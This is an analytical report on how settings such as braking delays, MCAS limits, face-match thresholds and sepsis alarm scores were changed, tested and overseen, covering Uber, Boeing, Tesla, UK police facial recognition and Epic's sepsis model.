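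Uber had removed the second person from its cars about five months before the crash. That person mainly took notes, but could also notice a hazard or a colleague looking at a phone. After the change, the one-second pause stayed the same length but became more dangerous, because a human was less likely to act during it.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The finding about distraction is sound, because an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, but it can mislead on its own. The same report describes people as very poor at watching automation for rare failures, so a company that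 relies on such monitoring should expect it to fail.

The recommendations dealt with who reviews a test programme:

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, should make developers submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and should evaluate it. Submission was voluntary, and only 16 companies had done it, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.
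- Arizona should require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate it before granting a permit.
- The association of state vehicle administrators should encourage other states to do the same.
- Uber should finish setting up a safety management system.

None of these requires a developer to disclose particular values or report changes to them. A company could submit a good plan and lengthen a braking delay the following month, and the reviewers would learn of the change only if they had asked for the length of the delay.

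### The Boeing 737 MAX: one number changes

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved conventional software with fixed rules, not AI. They are relevant because a single limit rose fourfold late in development, and some of the people assessing the aircraft did not learn of the change.

The software, called MCAS, pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces its history. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speeds, in conditions airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On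 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees.

The limit applied to each activation, and MCAS could activate repeatedly. Two activations that the pilots did not reverse would add up to 5 degrees. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered it more than 20 times. Boeing had already built a more cautious version for an air force tanker. That version acted only once per activation, had limited power, took readings from at least two sensors, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the controls. The airliner's version relied on one sensor, and stopping it required a separate emergency procedure.

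Boeing's safety rating for MCAS also depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise a false activation within four seconds. Insurance Journal, citing the government's timeline, reports that under this assumption Boeing gave MCAS a less critical rating and avoided more complex safety assessments. But in a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing repeatedly cited this test in internal documents but never reported it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because no specific rule required it to.

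### Who knew about the new figure

The record is more complicated than simple concealment. *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (Seattle Times, 2019) reported that the safety analysis Boeing supplied for certification still gave the limit as 0.6 degrees. An international review panel, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) also reports that Boeing had not submitted documents on the increase in MCAS's power.

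The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) compiled a timeline of the certification at the request of the transport secretary and members of Congress. Its investigators learned that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew about the expanded range. Courthouse News reports that the certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed told investigators they did not know. Boeing maintains that it told regulators about the expanded range many times, and that FAA staff saw the new version at work in test flights.

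Both accounts can be true. A flight-test pilot who watches MCAS operate normally learns that it works at low speed, but not necessarily that a document in another office contains an old limit or that the hazard rating depends on a four-second response. In a reply quoted by Insurance Journal, the FAA conceded that poor communication with Boeing and inside the agency had left it with an incomplete understanding of the changes.

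Boeing's presentation of MCAS made this more likely. Notes from a 2013 meeting show Boeing employees planning to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, since a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". A 2012 technical briefing mentioned it in two lines of text across 482 slides. On the morning managers approved the stronger version, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew. As a result, the crews who were supposed to respond to MCAS within four seconds had no description of it.

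An FAA spokesman told the New York Times that the increase did not trigger a new safety assessment because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which the agency took to be high-speed cruise (*Boeing Built Deadly Assumptions Into 737 Max, Blind to a Late Design Change*, 2019). The spokesman also said that lower speeds often call for larger control movements. The explanation is reasonable for normal operation, because slower air exerts less force on the tail, but it does not address a false activation shortly after take-off, when the crew has little height in which to recover.

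Under the nuclear rule on changes, Boeing would have had to say in writing whether the new limit made a malfunction more than minimally worse. It might have answered no, relying on its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, but an inspector would then have had the old limit, the new limit and that assumption on one page.

The FAA at first kept the right to approve the two main safety analyses that covered MCAS. It handed one back to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, then certified the aircraft that March. HSToday reports that a later audit by the Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, and that limitations in the FAA's guidance had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. An unfinished FAA review written after the first crash also found no breach of the rules. The rules were therefore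 a large part of the problem, because they allowed a manufacturer to quadruple a limit without making sure that everyone who relied on the old one had approved the new one.

The crashes killed 346 people, 189 on the Lion Air flight and 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Boeing then redesigned MCAS so that it compares two sensors and does not activate repeatedly. Both changes restored protections that the tanker already had.

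### Rolling stops and "Mad Max"

Regulators can also act on a setting before anyone is known to have been hurt. In January 2022, Tesla filed a recall report with NHTSA for 53,822 cars running a test version of "Full Self-Driving", software that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. The software had a function that let the car roll through a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph.

Tesla introduced the rolling-stop function in October 2020. According to its recall report, a car could make a rolling stop only if the driver had chosen a profile that allowed it, every road into the intersection had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good enough, and the software had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable the function with an over-the-air software update. It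 said it knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function.

Tesla's design had some merit, since a car moving at 5.6 mph can stop in about half a metre once it brakes, and many human drivers roll through empty intersections. But the conditions did not protect a pedestrian whom the software failed to detect. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software tracked a woman for more than five seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian. A full stop allows more time to catch such a mistake. The law also requires a full stop, so NHTSA did not need injury figures to object.

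In October 2025, Tesla added another driving profile, "Mad Max", which it described as driving faster and changing lanes more often than its "Hurry" profile. Drivers soon reported cars exceeding the speed limit. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information, and that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle and obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month, the agency had opened a wider investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, into traffic violations by cars using Tesla's driving software. By the end of 2025, it had not announced a defect finding or recall directed at the profile.

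Responsibility for the profile is split awkwardly between Tesla and the driver. Tesla sets the speed, gaps and lane changes for "Mad Max", and can change those values in an update while keeping the name. The driver chooses the profile by name and may never have seen the values, but is responsible for the violation if the car speeds, according to NHTSA's statement. The arrangement has some logic, since the driver can watch the speedometer and intervene. But it leaves monitoring to the driver, whom the Tempe investigators considered badly suited to it, and the other three jobs to Tesla.

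It is also in tension with the 2022 recall. Drivers had selected those profiles too, yet NHTSA treated the rolling stop as a vehicle defect that the manufacturer had to fix. The two positions are legally compatible, since a driver can be fined for speeding and the manufacturer required to recall the car for the same behaviour. But if a regulator relied only on the driver's duty, nobody outside Tesla would approve the values behind the profile's name.

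### From one crash to a rate

An investigation can show in detail how a setting led to harm. In its Tempe investigation, the NTSB had second-by-second recordings, a simulation with the safeguard switched on and a track test, and all three supported the same conclusion. Few statistical studies could separate the effect of a one-second delay from the other differences between journeys.

The simulations should be treated with some caution because the companies involved ran them. Uber fed the recorded sensor data into its September 2018 software and reported that it would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. By then its engineers had spent six months changing the software with this crash in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would perform in a different case.

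Investigators also see only the cases that ended badly. Suppose the software declares 1,000 emergencies, of which 10 are real. A one-second pause makes those 10 more dangerous but spares the other 990 cars a needless emergency stop. If one needless stop in 100 causes a rear-end collision, the pause prevents about 10 collisions. To judge whether the pause is worth having, investigators need to know how many emergencies are real and how severe each kind of crash is, and they can't learn either from investigating one death.

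Uber had some reason to worry about needless stops. Before the Tempe crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking. It accepted that a brief pause may be reasonable in an experimental system, but objected to combining it with a design that did not brake for a crash that was already unavoidable. Uber later reported that removing the pause had not increased false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence for driving at 45 mph in Tempe.

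Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, but even if the software had never changed, that many trips without a death would rule out only death rates above about one in 17,000 trips. To learn how often a delay or limit causes harm, someone has to record every time it takes effect, including the many times when nothing happens. Uber's cars could have logged each one-second pause and what the object turned out to be, so that a reviewer could compare the needless stops the pauses prevented with the real hazards they made worse.

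## Laboratory tests and police records of the face-match threshold

Unlike a crash investigator, a laboratory can test a system on thousands of cases with known answers and count the errors at every setting. Laboratory figures exist for each threshold of the face-matching software that British police use, and documents describe what happened when police chiefs raised a threshold.

### What the score measures

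Face-matching software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares two lists to produce a similarity score, and reports a match if the score is above the operating threshold. In a *retrospective* search, an officer submits a still image of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's camera, and the software returns the most similar photographs in a database. In *live* use, the software compares passers-by filmed by street cameras with a watchlist and alerts nearby officers to matches. A *false match* occurs when the software reports two different people as the same person.

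Most pairs of strangers get low similarity scores, but some score high, and the threshold is meant to exclude those. The same threshold can produce more false matches in one group than in another because strangers in that group may score higher against each other. Suppose the software searches for people who aren't in the database, and the highest score in each search averages 0.60 for group A and 0.68 for group B, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.08 in both. At a threshold of 0.80, 0.6% of group A's searches and 6.7% of group B's produce a false match, so a difference of 0.08 in the average makes group B's rate about 11 times as high. At 0.70, the rates are 11% and 40%, so the ratio drops below four, but the gap grows from 6 percentage points to about 30.

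A common explanation for such a shift is that the training photographs contained fewer faces from some groups, so the network learned less about how their members' faces differ.

### The 2025 test of the database software

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. Police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches on it each month using software from the company Cognitec, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's national measurement institute, describes its test of that software in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

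The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The laboratory placed one photograph of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly between Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph it had left out.

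With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also returns candidates when the person isn't in the database, and all of them are wrong. The false-match rates below are the share of searches for people not in the database that returned at least one candidate above the threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all volunteers | Black women | White women |
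|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Each successive reduction in the threshold adds fewer correct matches and more false ones. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 finds the right person in another 0.5% of searches and adds false matches in another 10.4%. If half of all searches are for people in the database, the cost-ratio rule supports that reduction only if a miss is about 20 times as bad as a false match.

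At 0.80, the false-match rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers (9.9% for women and 0.4% for men). By age, it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over. The database contained equal numbers of photographs from each ethnic group, so the number of photographs can't explain the differences between those groups.

The 0.04% rate has a standard error as large as the estimate and probably reflects a single false match. The 9.9% rate comes from 60 women, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The difference between the groups is far too large to be due to chance, but any claim that one rate is a hundred times another depends on a handful of searches. The ratio is also a poor guide to setting the threshold. When the threshold is lowered from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio between the rates for Black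 and white women falls from about 100 to about 5, which could make the system look fairer even though the gap widens from 10 percentage points to 57.

At 0.85, the laboratory no longer found statistically significant differences in false matches between the six groups. But only about eight of the 3,914 searches (0.2%) produced false matches, too few to show that the groups' rates were equal. At 0.90, there were no false matches, but the miss rates became unequal. The software found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. Police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, and at 0.90 a Black missing person would be the most likely to stay unidentified. Of the five settings, 0.85 came closest to giving the groups equal rates of both kinds of error.

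A false match harms the stranger in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted picture. The two usually belong to the same group. To estimate who these strangers would be in practice, the laboratory reweighted its results to match the people police arrest. White men made up 69% of arrests among the six groups, but only 29% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men made up 7% of arrests and 27% of the false candidates, and Black women made up 1% of arrests and 9% of the false candidates. The laboratory notes that the mix of people whose pictures police submit can matter more than the algorithm's bias. With equal numbers from each group, Black women would have made up 37% of the false candidates rather than 9%.

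### From volunteers to real searches

The volunteers' pictures were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police submit frames from security cameras, doorbells, dashcams and phones. The National Physical Laboratory explains that picture quality can change the scores of both true and false matches, so a threshold may need tuning to the pictures it will be used on. The Home Office's claim that the police setting returns the true match in over 99% of searches therefore applies to clear photographs of cooperative people.

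The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, so each search compares the face with many more strangers. If every photograph had the same independent chance of producing a false match, a rate of 0.2% with 180,000 photographs would rise to about 19% with 19 million. This assumption is crude, because many people appear in the database more than once, but an approver shouldn't treat 0.2% as the rate in actual use.

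Live cameras also film people who walk past at an angle without posing, and the software compares them with a watchlist that may hold a few thousand faces. Almost no one who passes is on the list, so even a tiny false-match rate can produce more false alerts than true ones. The laboratory's test of Cognitec's software covered only searches of still images and did not include the officers who check the results.

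### A month at a higher threshold

In September 2024, about a year before the laboratory's report came out, police chiefs learned from an earlier review by the same laboratory that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, draws this account from police documents.

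The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from about 14,000 searches with a possible match to about 3,500. According to the council's documents, the change greatly reduced the effect of bias but also damaged "operational effectiveness". Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council's decision was reversed the next month.

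Those two percentages don't show how many real suspects the higher threshold lost. In the laboratory, the software still found 92% of people at a threshold of 0.90. If it performed as well on police pictures as on the volunteers' photographs, nearly all the candidates removed by the higher threshold would have been strangers. But if blurred pictures lower the scores of true matches to between the two thresholds, many of those candidates would have been the right person. Police could have found out by sampling searches in which only the lower threshold returned a candidate and checking how many of those candidates other evidence later confirmed.

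Forces probably didn't have the records to do this. *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, reports that the police inspectorate examined retrospective searching in 2026 and found that forces generally couldn't show clear improvements in performance from using it. A count of leads measures how much material officers receive, and it goes up when the threshold goes down, whether or not the extra candidates are the right people.

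The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the database now uses. A rough guess from the published figures is about 0.80 or lower. In the laboratory's table, finding the right person in over 99% of searches corresponds to thresholds in that range, where at least 2.7% of searches for people not in the database produced a false match.

### The argument over the lower setting

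Police have a reasonable argument for a low threshold. A search produces a list of candidates for people to examine, and the Home Office says that police treat the result as intelligence, never as evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer compares them again and looks for other evidence before acting. If these checks work, a false match does little harm because an officer can discard it in a minute, but a miss may leave a rapist unidentified because officers never see the right candidate. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025.

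Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that wrong matches waste police time. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, objects to police running the software at "biased settings" against millions of custody photographs that it says police hold unlawfully.

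Much of this dispute depends on how well the human checks work, and there are reasons to doubt them. The software picks candidates who resemble the person in the picture, so the reviewer sees only people who look like the suspect. The reviewer will therefore tend to make the same mistakes as the software, much like a guard model trained on the same data as the model it monitors. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after a retrospective search wrongly linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that they held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest, and acknowledged in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed to it.

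HMICFRS reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the announcement of its 2026 inspection, that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a match. Biometric Update adds that roughly a third of officers either wrongly believed that a match meets the legal standard for evidence of identification or were unsure. The Home Office had named training among its main safeguards, but in its survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could recall no training on facial recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the true share may be different.

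Even if reviewers rejected 95% of false candidates from every group, a group with ten times as many false candidates would still end up with ten times as many wrong suspects. The absence of reported wrongful arrests by November 2025 is also weak evidence, because it depends on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes. Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a wrong match.

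The police may still be right that a low threshold followed by careful review identifies more offenders without causing unacceptable harm. To show this, they would need the reviewers' error rates for each group on real police pictures. The laboratory's test did not measure these error rates, and after a month the council allowed the lower threshold again because of complaints about lost leads.

### What the regulator knew

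The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, including against the police. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025), its deputy commissioner said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. By then, police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. They had raised the threshold because of it and then lowered it again, and the ICO had no chance to question either decision.

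The ICO then raised its concerns. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing*, from August 2026, lists the response as staff training, oversight reporting, equality assessments and plans to replace the algorithm. None of these measures changes the threshold. The ICO is monitoring cases of harm from wrong matches and reserves the right to take further action.

The replacement has taken longer than officials first suggested. In December 2025 the Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026, and the software was due to enter service that year. In November 2026 the Home Office said that forces could start using the new algorithm in 2027. It had said in 2025 that the algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", but a year later it called the algorithm "without bias". The earlier wording is better because it makes the claim depend on the setting. Cognitec's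 software also had no significant demographic differences in false matches at a threshold of 0.85, but police were apparently using a lower one. Whoever chooses the new threshold will face the same pressure to produce more leads.

### Who sets the threshold for live cameras

Each force chooses its own threshold for live use, and most forces that publish theirs cite the same test. In that test, the laboratory assessed NEC software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, using the volunteer data collected in 2022. The police summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), reports that the live system had settings at which performance did not differ significantly between groups. For retrospective searches, it reports no variation between groups. This result is hard to interpret without knowing the setting used, because Cognitec's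 software also performed almost identically across groups when no threshold applied.

According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, the laboratory recommends 0.64 for live use. The Metropolitan Police used a minimum of 0.6 until July 2024 and has used 0.64 since. It says the laboratory's finding shows that the system is accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at both values.

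| Who runs the system | Use | Threshold | Control over changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | Live, NEC | 0.64 since July 2024 | The force |
| South Wales Police | Live, NEC | 0.64 | The force; lowering it requires "a full rationale" in an application |
| Essex Police | Live, Corsight | 55 since August 2024 | The force |
| Immigration Enforcement | Live | 0.64 | The Home Office, through its guidance |
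| All forces, on the national database | Retrospective, Cognitec | Undisclosed | National Police Chiefs' Council |

The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores depend on the algorithm, so comparing 0.64, Essex's 55 and the 0.80 in the Cognitec test does not show which threshold is stricter. It would make no sense to set one threshold for every force while forces use different software. Setting maximum error rates, measured in the same way for each product, could work instead.

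South Wales Police comes closest to proper change control, since anyone who wants a lower threshold must record the reason, but the force approves the change itself. Biometric Update cites Labour MP Dawn Butler's observation that police can lower their thresholds without judicial oversight. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition, finding that the policy sufficiently constrained the force.

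In 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, one of the people who brought that challenge, and threatened him with arrest after a live system matched him to a picture of his brother. The laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins, whose scores against each other fell within the usual range for two pictures of one person. A threshold high enough to tell such pairs apart would also reject many true matches, so officers need to give wrongly matched people a quick way to prove who they are.

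The evidence on Essex's setting is mixed. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports the laboratory's test of Corsight's software at thresholds of 50, 55 and 63, with watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 faces. Differences between groups were not significant at 55 or 63, but the summary does not report the same for 50. If there is a real difference at 50, Essex's threshold is only slightly above a level where groups' results differ. Two independent studies that Essex commissioned reached different conclusions about bias, and in March 2026 the force paused its cameras over concerns about accuracy and bias. It worked with Corsight on the software, revised its procedures, and later said it was confident it could resume. To its credit, Essex chose to pause, but another force with the same evidence could have carried on.

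Immigration Enforcement, part of the Home Office, published new guidance in October 2026. Under this guidance, the threshold stays at 0.64 and false alerts should generally be no more than 0.1%, or one per 1,000 comparisons (Biometric Update, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*). Each operation needs written authorisation from an official of at least Grade 7, a fairly senior civil service rank (Arthur, 2026, *UK Authorises Live Facial Recognition to Track Immigration Offenders*).

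Pairing the threshold with a measured error rate is an improvement, because it gives staff a reason to investigate if 0.64 stops working as expected. But the limit, a false-alert rate of 0.1% of faces, is loose. Hampshire's police scanned 406,001 faces in 20 live deployments over a year and made 26 arrests. The limit would have allowed them about 406 false alerts, or roughly 16 for each arrest. Immigration Enforcement's trials suggest that it could meet a much tighter limit. Its cameras at the Welsh port of Holyhead recorded 10,264 faces and raised two alerts, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). Even if both alerts were false, the rate would have been about a fifth of the limit.

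### The planned law and oversight body

On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would replace this patchwork. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises a specific law on police use, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, a statutory code of practice and a new watchdog. According to its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing overseers, with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

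Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* describes a body with the power to pause deployments. The Home Office describes a narrower power. In extreme cases where a force breaks the rules, the body can take enforcement action that could lead to a court injunction against using the technology, so the decision to stop the force would be a judge's. Courts can act quickly in an emergency, but the council's higher threshold lasted only about a month, so the body would have to hear about such a change promptly to act on it.

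None of this is law yet. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (17 November 2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but was still waiting for the government to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. He listed questions the plan leaves open, including who will judge whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, how national technical standards will emerge, and whether the new body will have enough money. The choice of a threshold falls under the first two.

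The government also wants to buy live systems centrally for all forces in England and Wales. Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition procurement under scrutiny in UK policing inquiry* notes that this could bring common requirements for accuracy and testing. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee is examining police technology, including procurement, and will take evidence until 3 February 2027. Central purchase would make it easier to set one well-tested threshold for all forces. But central control of the national database's single threshold did not stop police chiefs from abandoning the safer value within weeks. A duty to send the watchdog every test result and every change of threshold, with the reasons, would have shown that decision to someone outside the police while it could still be challenged.

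## Hospital studies of alarm and screening thresholds

American hospitals that use the same sepsis alarm each choose their own threshold, whereas British police chiefs set one threshold for a database that every force shares. Several of the hospitals have published their results, so researchers can compare sites as well as settings.

### What the vendor supplies and what the hospital decides

Hospitals that use Epic Systems' electronic health records can switch on a built-in sepsis model, which gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Higher scores mean higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Epic recommends a starting threshold, and the hospital decides which score triggers an alert, who receives it, and how long to silence further alerts for that patient.

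Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 healthcare organisations, many of which probably run several hospitals, were still using version 1.

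### Version 1 at a threshold of 6

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 of the sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At a threshold of 6, the alarm flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of the septic patients, so about one in eight flagged stays was a true case. Staff were already treating many of the septic patients it flagged. The alarm identified 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, one for every 38 stays it flagged.

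*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, reports that Epic objected to the researchers' low threshold, which it said suited a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. Epic added that each health system must set thresholds for each type of user. The article also notes that the researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. Epic's reply addresses only the false alarms. Changing the threshold can't fix a score that ranks patients badly. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of septic patients at 6 and could only have missed more at a higher setting.

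The same threshold produced a very different workload in Houston than in Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, and the alarm flagged 4.9% of them. Counting only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, the alarm caught 14.7% of cases and flagged 13 patients for each case it caught. Over the whole hospital stay, sensitivity rose to 41.5%, but half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun. The difference is partly because the Houston figures include emergency patients who went home, while the Michigan figures cover admitted patients. A nurse manager who copied the threshold from one site to the other would still have badly misjudged how many alerts to expect.

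Version 1 was also less accurate in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to a comparison of nine hospitals described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that in sicker patients, sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems.

A threshold can also become unsuitable after a hospital has chosen it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) applied a threshold of 6 to scores from before and after COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, because they had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were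 sicker. The study did not check whether the extra alerts were correct. At Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, within about four weeks of its first COVID-19 admission.

### Version 2 in six health systems

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covers four health systems, each of which had retrained version 2 on its own data. To compare them, the researchers found the score at which each health system's alarm caught 60% of septic patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the model without retraining at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, using the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested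 a retrained version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. The model ran silently at Tufts and Mass General Brigham, so clinicians never saw the scores.

| Health system | Hospital visits or stays | Threshold | Septic patients flagged | All patients flagged | Patients flagged per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 14 | 60% | about 19% | 7.7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 29 | 60% | about 15% | 3.8 |
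| Emory | 54,420 | 37 | 60% | about 8% | 4.0 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 103,818 | 35 | 60% | about 5% | 5.0 |
| Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | 25 | 62% | about 14% | 6.9 |
| Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 9 | 82% | about 21% | 8.7 |

If Michigan and Emory had both used a threshold of 25, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases and Emory more than 60%. Retraining explains some of this, because each site's scores come from a slightly different model. But Michigan also had to flag more than twice the share of patients that Emory did to reach the same sensitivity, and no choice of threshold would have removed that difference. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

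The 60% sensitivity also overstates the share of septic patients the model catches. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who became septic in that period. They made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as misses lowers sensitivity to about 42% at Michigan and about 54% at Emory. A hospital could probably gain more by running blood tests sooner than by adjusting the threshold.

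One threshold can also affect patients in the same hospital very differently. At Tufts, the alarm caught 67% of septic patients over 69 and 35% of those under 34. It falsely flagged about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis, and fewer than 1% of the younger ones. A lower threshold for young adults may be worth testing, although only 54 patients in that group had sepsis, so the 35% is a rough estimate.

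Dutta and colleagues chose 9 as the score that best balanced sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, giving the two rates equal weight. Because Mass General Brigham had about 33 patients without sepsis for every patient with it, this weighting treats a miss as roughly 33 times as bad as a false alarm. Two hospitals can also report different sensitivities for identical alarms if they define sepsis differently. Under three common definitions, the number of septic patients in the same records ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

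### Alarm fatigue

Nurses respond to individual alerts, and one patient can trigger many. At Tufts, the alarm wrongly flagged about six patients for each one it flagged correctly. When Tuttle and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score above the threshold, they found 24 false alerts for each true one, a level they consider probably unsustainable in routine care. In the four systems Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who became septic within 12 hours.

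Hospitals commonly reduce alerts by silencing the alarm for a while after it sounds. Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after every alert, and the model's score for ranking patients by risk fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms caused the alarm to be silent in the hours just before some patients became septic. The San Diego alarm goes silent only after a nurse has answered it, so its score may drop less.

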